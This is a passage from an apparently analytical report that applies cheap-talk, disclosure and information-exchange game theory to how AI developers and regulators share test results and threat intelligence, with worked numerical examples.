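| b | Single report | Two rounds | Mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 0.2 | 0.061 | 0.057 | 0.053 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.079 | 0.070 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

When the bias b is 1/2 or more, even a mediator cannot improve on babbling. At b = 0.4 a mediator could help a little, but Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative conversation without a mediator at biases above 1/√8 (about 0.35), though they could not rule one out.

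An optimal mediator gives false alarms on purpose. With b = 0.3, it would recommend a restriction of 0.7 for every model with danger above 0.867. For less dangerous models it would usually recommend 0.433, but about one time in seven it would recommend 0.7. The models for which it recommends 0.7 then have an average danger of 0.7, so the regulator is willing to follow the advice. Developers of very dangerous models are willing to admit the danger because the false alarms lower the restriction from about 0.93 to 0.7.

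An independent testing organisation might play this role between an AI developer and an agency, though this is an inference. The role would be strange, because the organisation would have to keep the developer's report from the agency, and both sides would have to trust it to raise false alarms at the agreed rate.

A binding rule would do better than a mediator. Goltsman and colleagues show that if the receiver can commit in advance, the best arrangement is to let the sender choose the action within a limit. At b = 0.3, the regulator would let the developer choose any restriction of at least 0.3. Developers with models below 0.6 would choose 0.3, and the others would choose a restriction 0.3 below their model's danger level. The regulator's loss would be 0.054, well below the minimum of 0.070 under any form of talk. An agency that can bind itself this way would gain much more from doing so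 than from adding meetings.

### Could a developer and an agency talk this way?

Chen and colleagues write that most economists regard long cheap talk "the way they consider tightrope walking: admirable, but knife-edge". They defend it by pointing out that it helps even in the standard model of cheap talk, not only in games theorists designed for the purpose. The answers below about whether it could help an actual agency are inferences from the model.

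Simultaneous announcements are the easiest requirement to meet. In Aumann and Hart's conversations, both sides speak at once instead of taking turns ("polite talk"). Two organisations could do this by opening sealed envelopes, or they could use a trusted public source of random numbers instead. The developer must also commit to its first message before it learns the result of the lottery that decides whether talk continues. Otherwise, a developer with a very dangerous model would call it moderately dangerous if it knew that talk would continue.

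A harder requirement is that the regulator accept the result when the lottery stops the talk. At b = 0.3, the regulator then knows that the model is either among the safest 4% or among the most dangerous 5%, and it must set a restriction of 0.545 without asking which. Its expected loss is 0.226, and one truthful answer would reduce that almost to zero.

The developer of a very safe model would want to give that answer. The agency could believe it, because the developer of a very dangerous model does not want a restriction of 0.02. If a developer refused to answer, the agency could then infer that the model was dangerous. This doesn't happen in the equilibrium, because both sides expect the agency to ignore anything said after the lottery. But that expectation is hard to sustain, because the agency and the safe developer would both gain if the agency acted on the answer.

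If developers foresaw that the agency would ask anyway, those with very dangerous models would no longer say "extreme". Saying it would bring a restriction of about 0.975 for certain, and at b = 0.3 even the developer of the most dangerous model prefers 0.5. The agency would again learn nothing. If the agency kept to the rule instead, about 4% of all models would be very dangerous ones that got a restriction of 0.545 after their developers had admitted that they were extreme. The agency would find that decision difficult to defend to a legislature after an accident.

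If the regulator acted repeatedly, timing could replace the lottery. Chen and colleagues note that their conversations are closely related to a game in which a patient sender keeps reporting on a fixed fact and the receiver acts at every moment. In the example above, an agency that heard "extreme" would hold the restriction at 0.545 for the first 86.4% of the period, then set it according to the developer's second answer for the rest. A developer that weighed all moments equally would face the same average loss as with the lottery. The agency would still have to wait before asking for the second answer.

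Both sides must also agree on which equilibrium they are in. At b = 0.3, a range of cut-offs is possible, each with its own lottery odds, and babbling is also an equilibrium. "Extreme" has no fixed meaning until both sides know the cut-offs, and the right odds depend on b, which a real regulator can only estimate.

Even a small mistake about b can make the procedure harmful. Suppose the regulator follows the rules for b = 0.3 but the developer's true bias is 0.35. A developer with a dangerous model says "extreme" only if it wants a restriction above 0.65, and no developer with a bias of 0.35 does. Only developers with models below 0.091 would say "extreme", and the regulator would usually impose 0.545 on these nearly harmless models. If the true bias were 0.25, only developers with models above 0.9 would say "extreme", and the regulator would usually impose 0.545 on those models too.

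The lottery has another drawback, because both sides dislike risk. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (2025) shows that, except in special cases, a cheap-talk outcome that involves chance is inefficient, meaning that some other outcome would be better for one side and no worse for the other.

In the example, the developer of a very dangerous model faces a gamble between restrictions of 0.545 and 0.975, and gets 0.603 on average. Both the developer and the regulator would prefer a guaranteed 0.603. But they cannot achieve this through talk alone, because developers with less dangerous models would then claim that their models were very dangerous too.

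Real meetings between a company and an agency may be useful for reasons the model leaves out. In the model, the developer knows the danger exactly and the regulator understands every message perfectly, so nobody needs a second meeting to explain a confusing test result. An agency has good reason to hold several meetings to clear up misunderstandings, but it shouldn't expect the extra meetings to make a biased developer more candid.

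Extra rounds also don't help when the developer wants the same response however dangerous its model is. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025), in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*, prove in a model of conflict between two groups that if every type of sender wants the same response, no finite number of cheap-talk rounds conveys any information. The last round conveys nothing, for the same reason that a single report conveys nothing when the developer always wants clearance. The round before it is then effectively the last, and so on back to the first.

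The proof assumes that messages alternate, so it does not cover simultaneous lotteries. But a lottery seems unlikely to help here. It worked at b = 0.3 because developers of very safe and very dangerous models wanted different results from it, and developers that all want clearance would all want the same result. This suggests, again as an inference, that an agency facing a developer that would release its model whatever the tests showed would decide no better after ten meetings than after one.

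## Trading information when each side knows what the other needs

In the games so far, only the developer had private information. But the regulator in the opening example knew of a group that was stuck at one step, and the developer knew that its model was good at that step. When each side has information the other needs, either can disclose some to get some back. Rosenberg and colleagues designed their coin game to study this motive on its own.

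### The coin game

Two coins are tossed once, before play begins, and each lands heads with probability 2/3. Each player sees only the other player's coin and guesses in every round how its own coin landed. The payoff is 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, but the players don't see their payoffs during play. A player who learns nothing from the other guesses heads every time and is right with probability 2/3.

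Applying this to AI is an inference, but suppose the developer decides each month whether to strengthen its safeguards against misuse through customer accounts or against theft of the model. The right choice depends on what adversaries are planning, which the regulator knows from its intelligence. The regulator decides each month whether to prepare power companies or hospitals for an attack. Its right choice depends on whether the model is better at cyberattacks or at biology, which the developer knows from its tests. The probability that adversaries are planning account misuse is 2/3, and the probability that the model is better at cyberattacks is also 2/3.

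Rosenberg and colleagues make three assumptions. Each player's payoff depends only on its own state and its own action, so the developer doesn't care what the regulator prepares for. The two states are independent, and so are the players' clues about them. The players cannot talk, and each learns from the other only by watching its actions.

The developer can therefore inform the regulator only through its choice of safeguard. Suppose both sides understand that guarding against theft means "biology". To send this signal, the developer must guard against the less likely attack, which lowers its chance of guessing correctly from 2/3 to 1/3.

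### Nobody wants to disclose last

If both sides know that the game ends after month 12, neither will give up anything in that month to inform the other, because the other has no later chance to reciprocate. A disclosure in month 11 could be rewarded only in month 12, and it won't be. The same reasoning applies to every earlier month. Rosenberg and colleagues prove that the only equilibrium payoff is then 2/3 for each player, although both could be right almost every time if they shared what they know.

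Even without a deadline, the exchange fails if one side tells everything at once. Once the regulator knows its own state for certain, it has nothing more to gain from the developer, so it won't accept a loss to send anything back. The developer can foresee this, so it won't disclose in the first place.

Cryptographers have met the same difficulty. Halpern and Teague, in *Rational Secret Sharing and Multiparty Computation*, studied players who each want to learn a secret and prefer that as few others as possible learn it. No mechanism with a fixed running time works for such players, but a randomised one does. *Pseudo-Equilibria* (2025) describes the version for three players, who broadcast messages simultaneously in iterations of four rounds. They learn the secret only in an iteration where three random bits all equal 1. If each bit is 1 half the time, this takes eight iterations on average,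 with no upper limit. Players can't plan to withhold in the last iteration because they don't know beforehand which one it will be.

Players can exchange information even when they know which disclosure will be the last, as long as making that disclosure doesn't lower their own payoff. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example in which each player knows the result of a fair coin toss that the other is trying to guess. Each can guess heads or tails, or take a safe action that always yields 2/3 of the payoff from a correct guess. In the first round, both players guess, and each uses its guess to hint at the other's coin. These guesses are right only half the time, so each player expects to lose 1/6 of the payoff from a correct guess compared with playing safe. The hint raises the other player's confidence to 2/3, which makes guessing and playing safe equally good for that player. In the second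 round, it can therefore use its choice between them to reveal everything it knows without lowering its expected payoff. A player that played safe in the first round would learn nothing more. If the players are patient enough, their later gains make up for the first-round loss, and they exchange all their information in two rounds.

### How an open-ended exchange works

The simplest equilibrium without a deadline trades information in small amounts. With δ = 0.9, it runs as follows in the AI example:

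1. In the first month, the developer guards against theft with probability 0.25 if the model is better at biology, and with probability 0.06 if it is better at cyberattacks. If the regulator sees it guard against theft, the probability of cyberattacks falls from 2/3 to 1/3 in the regulator's eyes. Otherwise it rises to 0.71.
2. If the developer guarded accounts, the exchange is over, and both sides make their best guess from then on.
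3. If the developer guarded against theft, the regulator replies in the next month. It sometimes prepares for the emergency it now considers less likely, and does so more often if adversaries are planning a theft.
4. The two continue to take turns until one of them makes its best guess when it is its turn to disclose.

The developer loses 1/3 of a correct guess by guarding against theft in the first month. The regulator's reply raises the developer's accuracy by an average of 0.041 from the third month onwards. Discounted to the first month, this gain totals 0.041 × 0.81/0.1, or 1/3. The developer is therefore indifferent between its two choices, so it is willing to let its private information determine the odds of each. The exchange achieves little, raising the regulator's average payoff from 0.667 to 0.704 and leaving the developer's at 0.667.

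Patient players (δ = 0.99, for example) can do much better by exchanging most of the information in the first two months. The developer's first choice now depends so closely on what it knows that the regulator's accuracy rises from 2/3 to 0.98. In the second month, the regulator raises the developer's accuracy to 0.98 if the developer guarded against theft in the first month, and to about 0.977 if it did not. This small difference compensates the developer for what it gives up by signaling.

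The regulator may also have sacrificed accuracy in the second month by preparing for the less likely emergency, which would have lowered its chance of being right from 0.98 to 0.02. The developer makes up for this through the small trades described above, which raise the regulator's accuracy by about 0.01 on average from the third month onwards. Over the whole game, the regulator averages about 0.977 and the developer 0.970.

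The first disclosures can be this large because the sender loses the same amount however much they reveal. A developer that guards against theft for a month gives up the equivalent of 1/3 of a correct guess, whether the regulator's accuracy then rises to 0.71 or to 0.98. Rosenberg and colleagues contrast this with contributions to a public good, where giving twice as much costs twice as much and contributions arrive slowly.

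Later disclosures reveal little information, but without them neither side would make the early ones. Each disclosure has to leave open the possibility of another, because a player who knew its disclosure was the last would refuse to make it. Rosenberg and colleagues call this an "indefinite, reciprocated, exchange" in the published version of their paper. Such an exchange can be short. With δ = 0.9, each step leads to another with a probability of only 0.12, but neither side knows in advance which step will be the last.

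The general theorem covers any finite number of states and actions, provided each player's information could change what the other does. As δ approaches 1, the players can reach any pair of payoffs between what they get on their own and what they would get if they shared all their information. In the coin game, each player's payoff can be anywhere between 2/3 and 1. Never disclosing is also an equilibrium, so patience doesn't guarantee exchange.

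Less patient players have to stop trading information earlier. With δ = 0.9, the two-month method can raise both sides' accuracy to 0.85, which gives average payoffs of about 0.83 and 0.78. Accuracy can't get much closer to 1, because a player that is almost certain loses nearly a whole correct guess when it signals and has little left to learn in return.

### When a player knows something about its own problem

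A developer usually has some idea of who might attack it. In the equilibria that Rosenberg and colleagues construct for such cases, each player begins by reporting what it knows about its own state. The other player needs this to work out how much the reporting player loses by each disclosure and how much to disclose in return.

These reports stay honest only if players must act on them for a while. Suppose a developer has evidence that an attack will be theft with probability 2/3 and account misuse with probability 1/3. It will be right two times in three if it reports this and guards against theft, but only one time in three if it claims that account misuse is likelier and then has to guard accounts. We again infer that an agency could use the same test by checking that a developer spends money on the threat it claims to fear.

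Sometimes a player already knows enough that nothing the other could say would change its action. It then has no reason to trade for information, so the other player has no one to trade with. If there is a 40% chance that the regulator is in this position, the developer's best possible average payoff is 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.6 × 1, or about 0.87. In the equilibrium for this case, both players use the second round to show whether they want to trade.

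The theorem's other conditions may fail between a developer and a regulator. If adversaries choose their method according to what the model is good at, the two states are correlated. Rosenberg and colleagues give an example of correlated states in which a player gains by deliberately making the wrong choice, because this leads the other player to reveal more. Their construction also fails if a player keeps receiving news about its own state, because the other player can no longer tell how much information to give in return. A regulator that continues to test the model itself would receive such news.

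The assumption that each side cares only about its own action remains the least realistic, because a developer also cares about any restrictions the regulator may impose after seeing its test results.

### What changes when talk is free

If the two players in the coin game could talk, with no direct effect on their payoffs, each could tell the other at the start how its coin landed, and both would guess correctly from then on. This is an equilibrium, because a lie would change only the other player's guess, which doesn't affect the liar's payoff. Talking in stages would add nothing, since each player could put everything in its first message.

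However, neither player has a positive reason to tell the truth. The developer would do equally well by lying or saying nothing, so a very small additional motive can decide what it does. If the regulator needs a day's work to declassify its briefing and this is the only exchange, it is better off not sending the briefing. If the developer slightly prefers that the agency prepare power companies, perhaps because preparing hospitals would make worse headlines, it says "cyberattacks" whatever its test results. But a developer that would suffer even a little from a badly prepared regulator strictly prefers to tell the truth.

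When parties have nearly independent interests and lose nothing by talking, goodwill therefore matters more than a schedule. Stages become useful when disclosure can harm the side that discloses, because each side can then make its next disclosure depend on the other's last one. Developers and regulators do face this risk, since a developer could give away trade secrets and an intelligence agency could expose a source.

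### A new fact every period

The exchange is easier to sustain when both sides keep learning new facts. Suppose each side learns one fact per period, and disclosing it raises the other side's payoff by v and lowers the discloser's by c. Both sides decide at the same time whether to disclose, and each keeps disclosing only if both have disclosed in every earlier period.

If they continue forever, each gets v − c per period, which is worth (v − c)/(1 − δ) today. A side that withholds its fact gets v once, pays nothing, and then gets nothing more. Disclosing is at least as good if

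(v − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ v, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/v.

With v = 10 and c = 4, the exchange lasts if δ is at least 0.4. Withholding is worth 10 whatever δ is. Continuing is worth 60 at δ = 0.9 but only about 8.6 at δ = 0.3, where both sides would withhold.

The two sides may have different costs and benefits. Each then compares its own cost of disclosing with the value of what it receives. The following figures are invented:

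| | Cost of disclosing | Value of what it receives | Smallest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 6 | 8 | 0.75 |
| Regulator | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |

If both sides have δ = 0.6, the simultaneous exchange fails because the developer would take the regulator's fact and withhold its own. The exchange can work if the developer discloses first in each period. If the developer withholds, it gets nothing even in the current period, so it does better to disclose and gain 8 − 6 = 2. The regulator already has the developer's fact when its turn comes, but it needs only δ ≥ 0.2 to prefer disclosing. The side with the weaker reason to keep the exchange going should therefore disclose first. That side could be the regulator if the figures were different or if the agency's leadership might not last the year.

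More frequent exchange also helps, if enough new facts arrive. A weight of 0.6 on next year corresponds to a weight of about 0.88 on the next quarter, which is above the developer's threshold of 0.75. The chance that the relationship will end makes exchange harder to sustain. If the relationship continues to the next period only with probability π, the condition becomes δπ ≥ c/v. With the same threshold, a developer with δ = 0.9 would then need π to be at least 0.83.

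If both sides know which period is the last, the exchange fails however patient they are. If they agree to trade facts for exactly eight quarters, both gain by withholding in the eighth. Neither then has a reason to disclose in the seventh, and so on back to the first, as in the coin game. With the figures in the table, the developer would forgo 2 per quarter and the regulator 8, for a combined 80 over the eight quarters before discounting. Disclosing in turn doesn't solve this, because whoever goes second in the last quarter will withhold.

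The condition assumes that each side can tell whether the other has disclosed a real fact. If a side can pass off an invented fact as real, it avoids the cost c, and the threat to stop trading does not deter it from doing so.

Suppose that each side has a fixed stock of information, as it would about one finished model, and can divide it into parts. Each part is r times the size of the one before, and its value and cost are proportional to its size. The same calculation gives the condition δr ≥ c/v. At δ = 0.9 and c/v = 0.2, r can be as low as 0.22, so each side can disclose 78% of its stock in the first round and 95% within two. If c/v is 0.75, r must be at least 0.83, so each side can disclose only 17% in the first round and about 84% within ten. Disclosure has to be slower when c/v is higher because what each side still stands to gain must always outweigh the cost of disclosing the current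 part.

This schedule also has no last part, unlike a plan with three reports on one model, the last just before general sale. If the developer discloses details against its own interest only to get threat intelligence in return, the theory predicts that such a plan will unravel. Both sides can avoid this if they expect to trade again over the next model. This is an inference from a very simple game, but it suggests that an agency should still have something to offer after the last scheduled report.

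In *Conversations among Competitors*, Stein (2008) models rivals who exchange ideas honestly without needing the threat of ending the conversation, because each can have a new idea only by building on the other's last one. A developer and an agency that design an evaluation together may be in a similar position, since a misleading answer from one would spoil the other's next suggestion. Stein also finds that underdeveloped ideas travel far through a network, while more valuable ones tend to stay within small groups.

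Gradual disclosure can help even when only one side has information and the other pays for it with money. In *Selling Information*, Hörner and Skrzypacz (2016) study an agent who can prove her competence to a firm but cannot expect payment once the firm has seen the proof. They show when it is best for her to give away part of the information and sell the rest in small pieces.

### Should the regulator speak first?

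An agency may encourage candour by sharing what it knows first, depending on the kind of information. Telling the developer which attack to guard against is the kind of trade described above. But the developer has good reason not to believe what the agency says about how dangerous the model is or how strict the agency intends to be.

*Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information* (Chen, 2009) adds an informed decision maker to Sobel and Crawford's model. In one of its examples, with the scale reversed to measure danger, b = 0.15. Before the developer reports, the regulator receives either alarming or reassuring intelligence about the AI model. The chance that the intelligence is alarming rises from 1/4 for a harmless model to 3/4 for the most dangerous one.

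Suppose the regulator announces its intelligence and the developer believes it. After an alarming announcement, the developer sends the graver of two messages only if the model's danger is above 0.868. After a reassuring one, it does so if the danger is above 0.75. The regulator's expected loss depends on its actual intelligence and on what it announced:

| Actual intelligence | Announces "alarming" | Announces "reassuring" |
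|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 0.0475 | 0.0307 |
| Reassuring | 0.055 | 0.039 |

In both cases, the regulator does better by announcing reassuring intelligence. A regulator that seems unworried will respond more mildly to any message, so more developers are willing to give a grave warning. But a developer that understands this will ignore the announcement. Chen proves that, under mild conditions, no equilibrium exists in which the decision maker truthfully reveals such a signal first. She concludes that organisations may do better when information flows from the bottom up.

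The regulator loses very little here by keeping quiet. Its expected loss is 0.0434 in the better of the two equilibria that Chen describes for a silent regulator, compared with 0.0432 if it could prove the content of its intelligence and 0.0433 if it had no intelligence. If the developer said nothing, the intelligence would lower the loss from 0.083 to 0.076. But its existence makes the developer's report less informative, and the two effects almost cancel out.

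*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) explains one reason for this. A decision maker with its own information makes better choices even after a vague message, so the expert loses less by being vague. An earlier version of the paper found that in a wide range of settings, the decision maker's information leaves both sides worse off.

An agency's private standard raises the same problem as its intelligence. Chen notes that a decision maker whose preferences are far from the expert's wants to appear closer to them. In the running example, suppose a strict regulator's preferences differ from the developer's by 0.2 and a lenient one's by 0.1. A developer facing a regulator it knows to be strict uses a cut-off of 0.9, and the regulator's loss is 0.061. If the strict regulator could pass for lenient, the developer would use a cut-off of 0.7 and the regulator's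 loss would fall to 0.031. Every agency therefore has reason to say it will react mildly to bad news, so a developer learns nothing from the claim.

Sometimes the regulator can share what it knows truthfully without getting a more precise report in return. Suppose it knows that attackers are unusually active, and both sides agree that this calls for a restriction 0.1 higher on any model. The regulator has no reason to lie about the attackers. But the developer's ideal restriction and the regulator's response to every message both rise by 0.1, so the cut-off stays at ½ + 2b and the developer's report is no more precise than before. Penn State's *Collaborative Research*, which summarizes a research project on conversation that ended in 2005, mentions "many circumstances" in which back-and-forth communication brings no information gains even though the decision maker is informed.

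Chen found an exception. In her example, the decision maker says whether its signal is neutral or points in some direction, but doesn't say which direction. This uncertainty makes the expert willing to reveal whether the state is extreme or moderate. However, the example works at b = 0.2499 and fails at b = 0.249, and no agency could know a company's bias that precisely.

Uncertainty about the regulator's evidence can still be useful. Chen shows that an expert may reveal something when it doesn't know the decision maker's signal but nothing when it does. A regulator in that position might therefore withhold its evidence even if it could prove it. *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) gives an example in which the receiver's private information benefits the sender, although the same information could only harm a sender that could commit to how it will report.

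If these results carry over to AI, an agency should share threat information early when that information would change a developer's safeguards, and ask for the developer's evidence in return. The agency should expect little from telling the developer how worried it is, or from saying how lenient it will be unless a rule binds it to that leniency.

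## Evidence that can be withheld but not faked

A developer can answer an agency's request for evidence with a statement or with material the agency can check. Suppose a new model completed 18 of 40 simulated cyberattacks. The developer could write that the model "showed limited offensive ability", but it could write the same after 4 successes or 36, so the statement is cheap talk. If the developer instead handed over the 40 tasks, the model's full outputs and access to the same version of the model, the agency could rerun the tasks. It would get about 18 successes and would catch a developer that had claimed 4. Handing over this material is therefore verifiable disclosure, although the developer can still leave tasks out.

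Such files are risky to publish. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns that releasing exact prompts may make misuse easier and makes it harder to show that developers did not train their models on the test. It recommends publishing aggregate results and giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists a more ambitious research aim, developing hardware that lets companies prove they are keeping their commitments without exposing proprietary information.

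### Why silence can count as bad news

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom suggested that the same model could describe a regulated firm and its regulator. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only unfavourable data, so the salesman discloses everything relevant. Economists call this result *unravelling* and credit it jointly to Milgrom's paper and Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*.

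The running example with b = 0.2 shows how it works. The developer can now either prove its model's danger θ or stay silent.

1. If every developer stayed silent, the regulator would set a restriction of 0.5. Developers with models below 0.5 would then prove it and get a lighter restriction. Those above 0.9 would also disclose, because 0.5 is too weak even for them.
2. Silence would now mean a danger between 0.5 and 0.9, so the regulator would answer it with 0.7. Developers with models between 0.5 and 0.7 would start to disclose, and those above 0.9 would go back to silence.
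3. Silence would now mean a danger between 0.7 and 1, and the regulator would answer it with 0.85. Developers below 0.85 would disclose, the answer to silence would rise to 0.925, and so on towards 1.

In the end, the regulator responds to silence with a complete ban, and every developer discloses. Proof leaves both sides better off on average than the best single cheap-talk report does. The regulator's loss falls from 0.061 to 0, and the developer's falls from 0.101 to 0.04.

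Proof also helps when a developer wants clearance whatever its tests show. In the earlier example, where three models in ten were dangerous, the regulator halted every model. If developers can prove that a model is safe, the regulator clears the seven safe models and halts the three whose developers stay silent.

Babbling is also much less plausible when there is proof. A regulator could still decide to ignore every file, but Milgrom excludes such equilibria because a decision maker that ignored precise and relevant evidence it had seen would be acting against its own interest.

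Unravelling requires a worst case that the regulator can assume when a developer stays silent. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* (Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, 2017) proves that full disclosure can fail if there is no limit to how bad the state can be. Whatever level of danger the regulator inferred from silence, developers whose models were slightly more dangerous than that would prefer to stay silent. This is probably not a serious problem for an AI agency, because it can always respond to silence by ordering a halt, and no proof of danger would lead to anything harsher.

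### When the regulator does not know which tests exist

A developer may stay silent because its results are bad or because it has run no test. According to *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019), Dye (1985) studied a sender that may have no evidence and can pretend to have none when it has some. Unravelling then fails because a sender cannot prove that it has no evidence.

A small calculation shows how much a developer can hide. Suppose it wants the lightest possible restriction, θ is uniform as before, and there is a probability p that it has no test result. Let t be the regulator's answer to silence. A developer with a result discloses it if θ is below t and hides it otherwise. The silent group consists of untested models, with an average danger of 0.5, and tested models above t. Its overall average must equal t, which gives

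t = 1/(1 + √p).

| Chance that there is no test result (p) | Results the developer hides |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.01 | above 0.91 |
| 0.1 | above 0.76 |
| 0.25 | above 0.67 |
| 0.5 | above 0.59 |

Even if the regulator is 99% sure that a result exists, developers can hide the worst 9% of results, which are the ones the regulator most needs to see.

A developer that would itself suffer from a disaster hides different results. With b = 0.1 and p = 0.25, the regulator answers silence with 0.56. Developers with results between 0.56 and 0.76 stay silent, and those with worse results disclose them, because 0.56 would be too lenient even for them. Hummel and colleagues found in general that senders that only want to look good withhold extremely bad news, while senders whose interests are roughly aligned with the receiver's withhold moderately bad news and disclose the extremes. They wrote about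 company managers and investors, and said their prediction had not yet been tested empirically. If it also holds for AI developers, an agency that receives an alarming file from a company should not conclude that the company would also have sent a moderately worrying one.

Milgrom acknowledged that his result assumes the buyer can verify both the data and the statement "I have reported everything I know". A regulator can come closer to this by learning which tests a developer ran, for example through audits required by law, even if it doesn't see all the results at first. Once it knows a test took place, it can treat the developer's silence about that test as bad news.

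The agency must also have time to read what it gets. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only a few of the salesman's observations, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. By analogy, suppose a developer has 40 test results spread evenly over a danger scale from 0 to 1, and the agency can examine five. The five mildest would all score below about 0.12, although the average of all 40 is 0.5. A careful agency would assume that the other 35 were no milder than the worst of the five, so it would not be fooled, but it would learn less than from five tests it chose itself.

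A developer may also stay silent because detailed logs could give away trade secrets. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that the harm from disclosing stops unravelling only if it outweighs the benefit. For the most dangerous models, even a small harm does this, because their developers gain almost nothing from proof. Suppose again that the developer wants the lightest possible restriction, and that disclosing is as bad for it as an extra restriction of 0.1. The regulator then answers silence with a restriction of 0.9, and developers with models above 0.8 stay silent. If the regulator could halve the harm by keeping the logs secure, only developers with models above 0.9 would stay silent.

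*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) says that in many settings it is wrong to assume that senders would rather reveal their type than have the receiver group them with others. In the next example, the sender prefers to leave the receiver with some doubt.

### Hinting first and proving later

Forges and Koessler (2006), in *Long Persuasion Games*, found that an expert can do better by delaying proof. In their leading example, an expert knows which of two equally likely states is true, and a decision maker chooses among five actions. The original actions are abstract, so the AI labels below are only an illustration. Each pair gives the developer's payoff first and the regulator's second.

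| Regulator's response | The danger is in cyber | The danger is in biology |
|---|---|---|
| Strict biology rules | 5, 0 | 1, 10 |
| Mild biology rules | 3, 4 | 3, 9 |
| General halt | 0, 7 | 0, 7 |
| Mild cyber rules | 4, 9 | 5, 4 |
| Strict cyber rules | 2, 10 | 6, 0 |

The regulator wants strict rules for whichever of the two dangers is real, and the developer would most like strict rules for the other one. When the two dangers are equally likely, the regulator's best choice is a general halt, which gives the developer a payoff of 0 and the regulator a payoff of 7. Cheap talk cannot change this, even with many rounds or a mediator. If the regulator's response depended on what the developer said, the developer would always prefer to say what it was supposed to say when the other danger was real.

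Now suppose the developer can prove in a single message which danger is real. If the regulator responds to silence with a halt, the developer always discloses and gets a payoff of 2 for a cyber danger or 1 for a biological one. The regulator gets 10.

The developer can do slightly better by disclosing only sometimes. In another equilibrium, when the danger is cyber, the developer proves it one time in three and otherwise stays silent. It always stays silent when the danger is biological. After silence, the probability that the danger is biological is 3/5, so mild biology rules and a halt are equally good for the regulator. If the regulator then chooses the mild rules two times in three, the developer gets 2 in both states. The regulator's average payoff is 7.5. No single-stage equilibrium gives the developer more than 2 in both states.

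With three stages the developer can get 3 in both states:

1. The developer hints at the danger without proof, and the hint is right with probability 3/4. If it hints at biology, talk ends and the regulator imposes mild biology rules, which give the developer 3 in either state.
2. If it hints at cyber, the two sides hold a jointly controlled lottery with even odds. If the lottery stops the talk, the regulator imposes mild cyber rules.
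3. If talk goes on, the developer proves which danger is real, and the regulator imposes strict rules for it.

After a cyber hint, the developer gets 4 or 2 if the danger is in cyber, and 5 or 1 if it is in biology, with equal probability in each case. Both average 3, the same as after a biology hint, so the developer gains nothing by changing the odds of a true hint. If it refused to show its proof in the last stage, the regulator would order a halt and the developer would get 0.

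The developer has to give the proof late. If it gave proof at the start, the regulator would have no doubt left and would go straight to strict rules. If it could never give proof, the talk could not end in an outcome bad enough to balance the mild cyber rules, and the developer would always hint at whichever danger suited it.

Staging helps the developer in this example, but the regulator would do better with full disclosure at once. Forges and Koessler calculate the regulator's expected payoff as 8.31 from the three stages, compared with 10 from full disclosure, 7.5 from partial disclosure and 7 from a halt. An agency that would otherwise get only partial disclosure might therefore accept this schedule, but one that could get all the evidence at once would have no reason to.

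The lottery here is easier to defend than the one in the conversation without proof, where developers of very safe models wanted to keep talking after the lottery had stopped the talk. When the lottery stops the talk here, no developer volunteers proof, because doing so would lower its payoff from 4 to 2 or from 5 to 1. The regulator could threaten to order a halt unless it saw proof. But because it still thinks cyber is three times as likely as biology, mild cyber rules are worth 7.75 to it and a halt only 7, so the threat is not credible unless a refusal changes its beliefs.

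When talk continues, a refusal does have to change the regulator's beliefs. The regulator prefers a halt only if it thinks the probability of cyber is between 2/5 and 3/5. Both sides must therefore interpret a refusal differently depending on the lottery's outcome, which is a lot to expect of a company and an agency that may do this only once.

### Rivals who need each other's clues

So far in this section, only one side has had evidence. In *Quid pro quo*, Blume and Park (2022) study two rivals who both have evidence and would each prefer to act on it alone. In their example, two journalists from competing publishers want to name the factory that caused a chemical spill. Each has a list of suspects, and they know that exactly one factory is on both lists. In each period, a journalist can disclose names from the list, publish an accusation or do nothing. Disclosures must be truthful but can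 be incomplete.

A journalist who alone publishes the right name gains α, and the rival who gets beaten receives β, which is negative. A false accusation costs the accuser far more, so γ is much lower than β. The analysis requires that

(2α + γ)/2 < β and α + 2β > 0.

The first condition stops the journalists from guessing. The second keeps the loss from being beaten small enough that a one-in-three chance of winning is worth taking. Suppose α = 3, β = −1, γ = −9 and δ = 0.9, which satisfy both conditions.

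Start with two suspects on each list. If neither journalist shares anything, both are stuck. Now suppose the second journalist discloses one name. With probability 1/2 it is also on the first journalist's list. He then knows it is the culprit and publishes in the next period. Otherwise he does nothing, and she can infer from this that her other suspect is guilty. Her expected payoff is

(δβ + δ²α)/2 = (−0.9 + 2.43)/2 = 0.765.

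Blume and Park call this the *screening motive*. She discloses to learn from her rival's failure to act, and needs nothing from him in return.

Now give the first journalist three suspects and leave the second with two. He discloses one name. If it is not the culprit, she discloses one of hers for the reason just described. Three outcomes are equally likely:

- His disclosed name is the culprit, and she publishes in the second period. He gets δβ = −0.9.
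- Her disclosed name is the culprit, and he publishes in the third period. He gets δ²α = 2.43.
- Neither name is the culprit. She learns this from his silence and publishes in the fourth period. He gets δ³β = −0.729.

His expected payoff is the average, about 0.27. Disclosing is worthwhile for him because he may get a name back, which is the *quid pro quo motive*. If he disclosed two names at once, she would win two times in three and he would learn the answer only in the remaining case, so his expected payoff would be (−1.8 + 2.43)/3 = 0.21. If he disclosed all three, she would certainly win and he would get −0.9.

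The two motives depend on each other. Reciprocity alone could not start the exchange, for the same reason it could not in the coin game with a known end. But here the journalist who makes the last disclosure still benefits, because they learn from the response.

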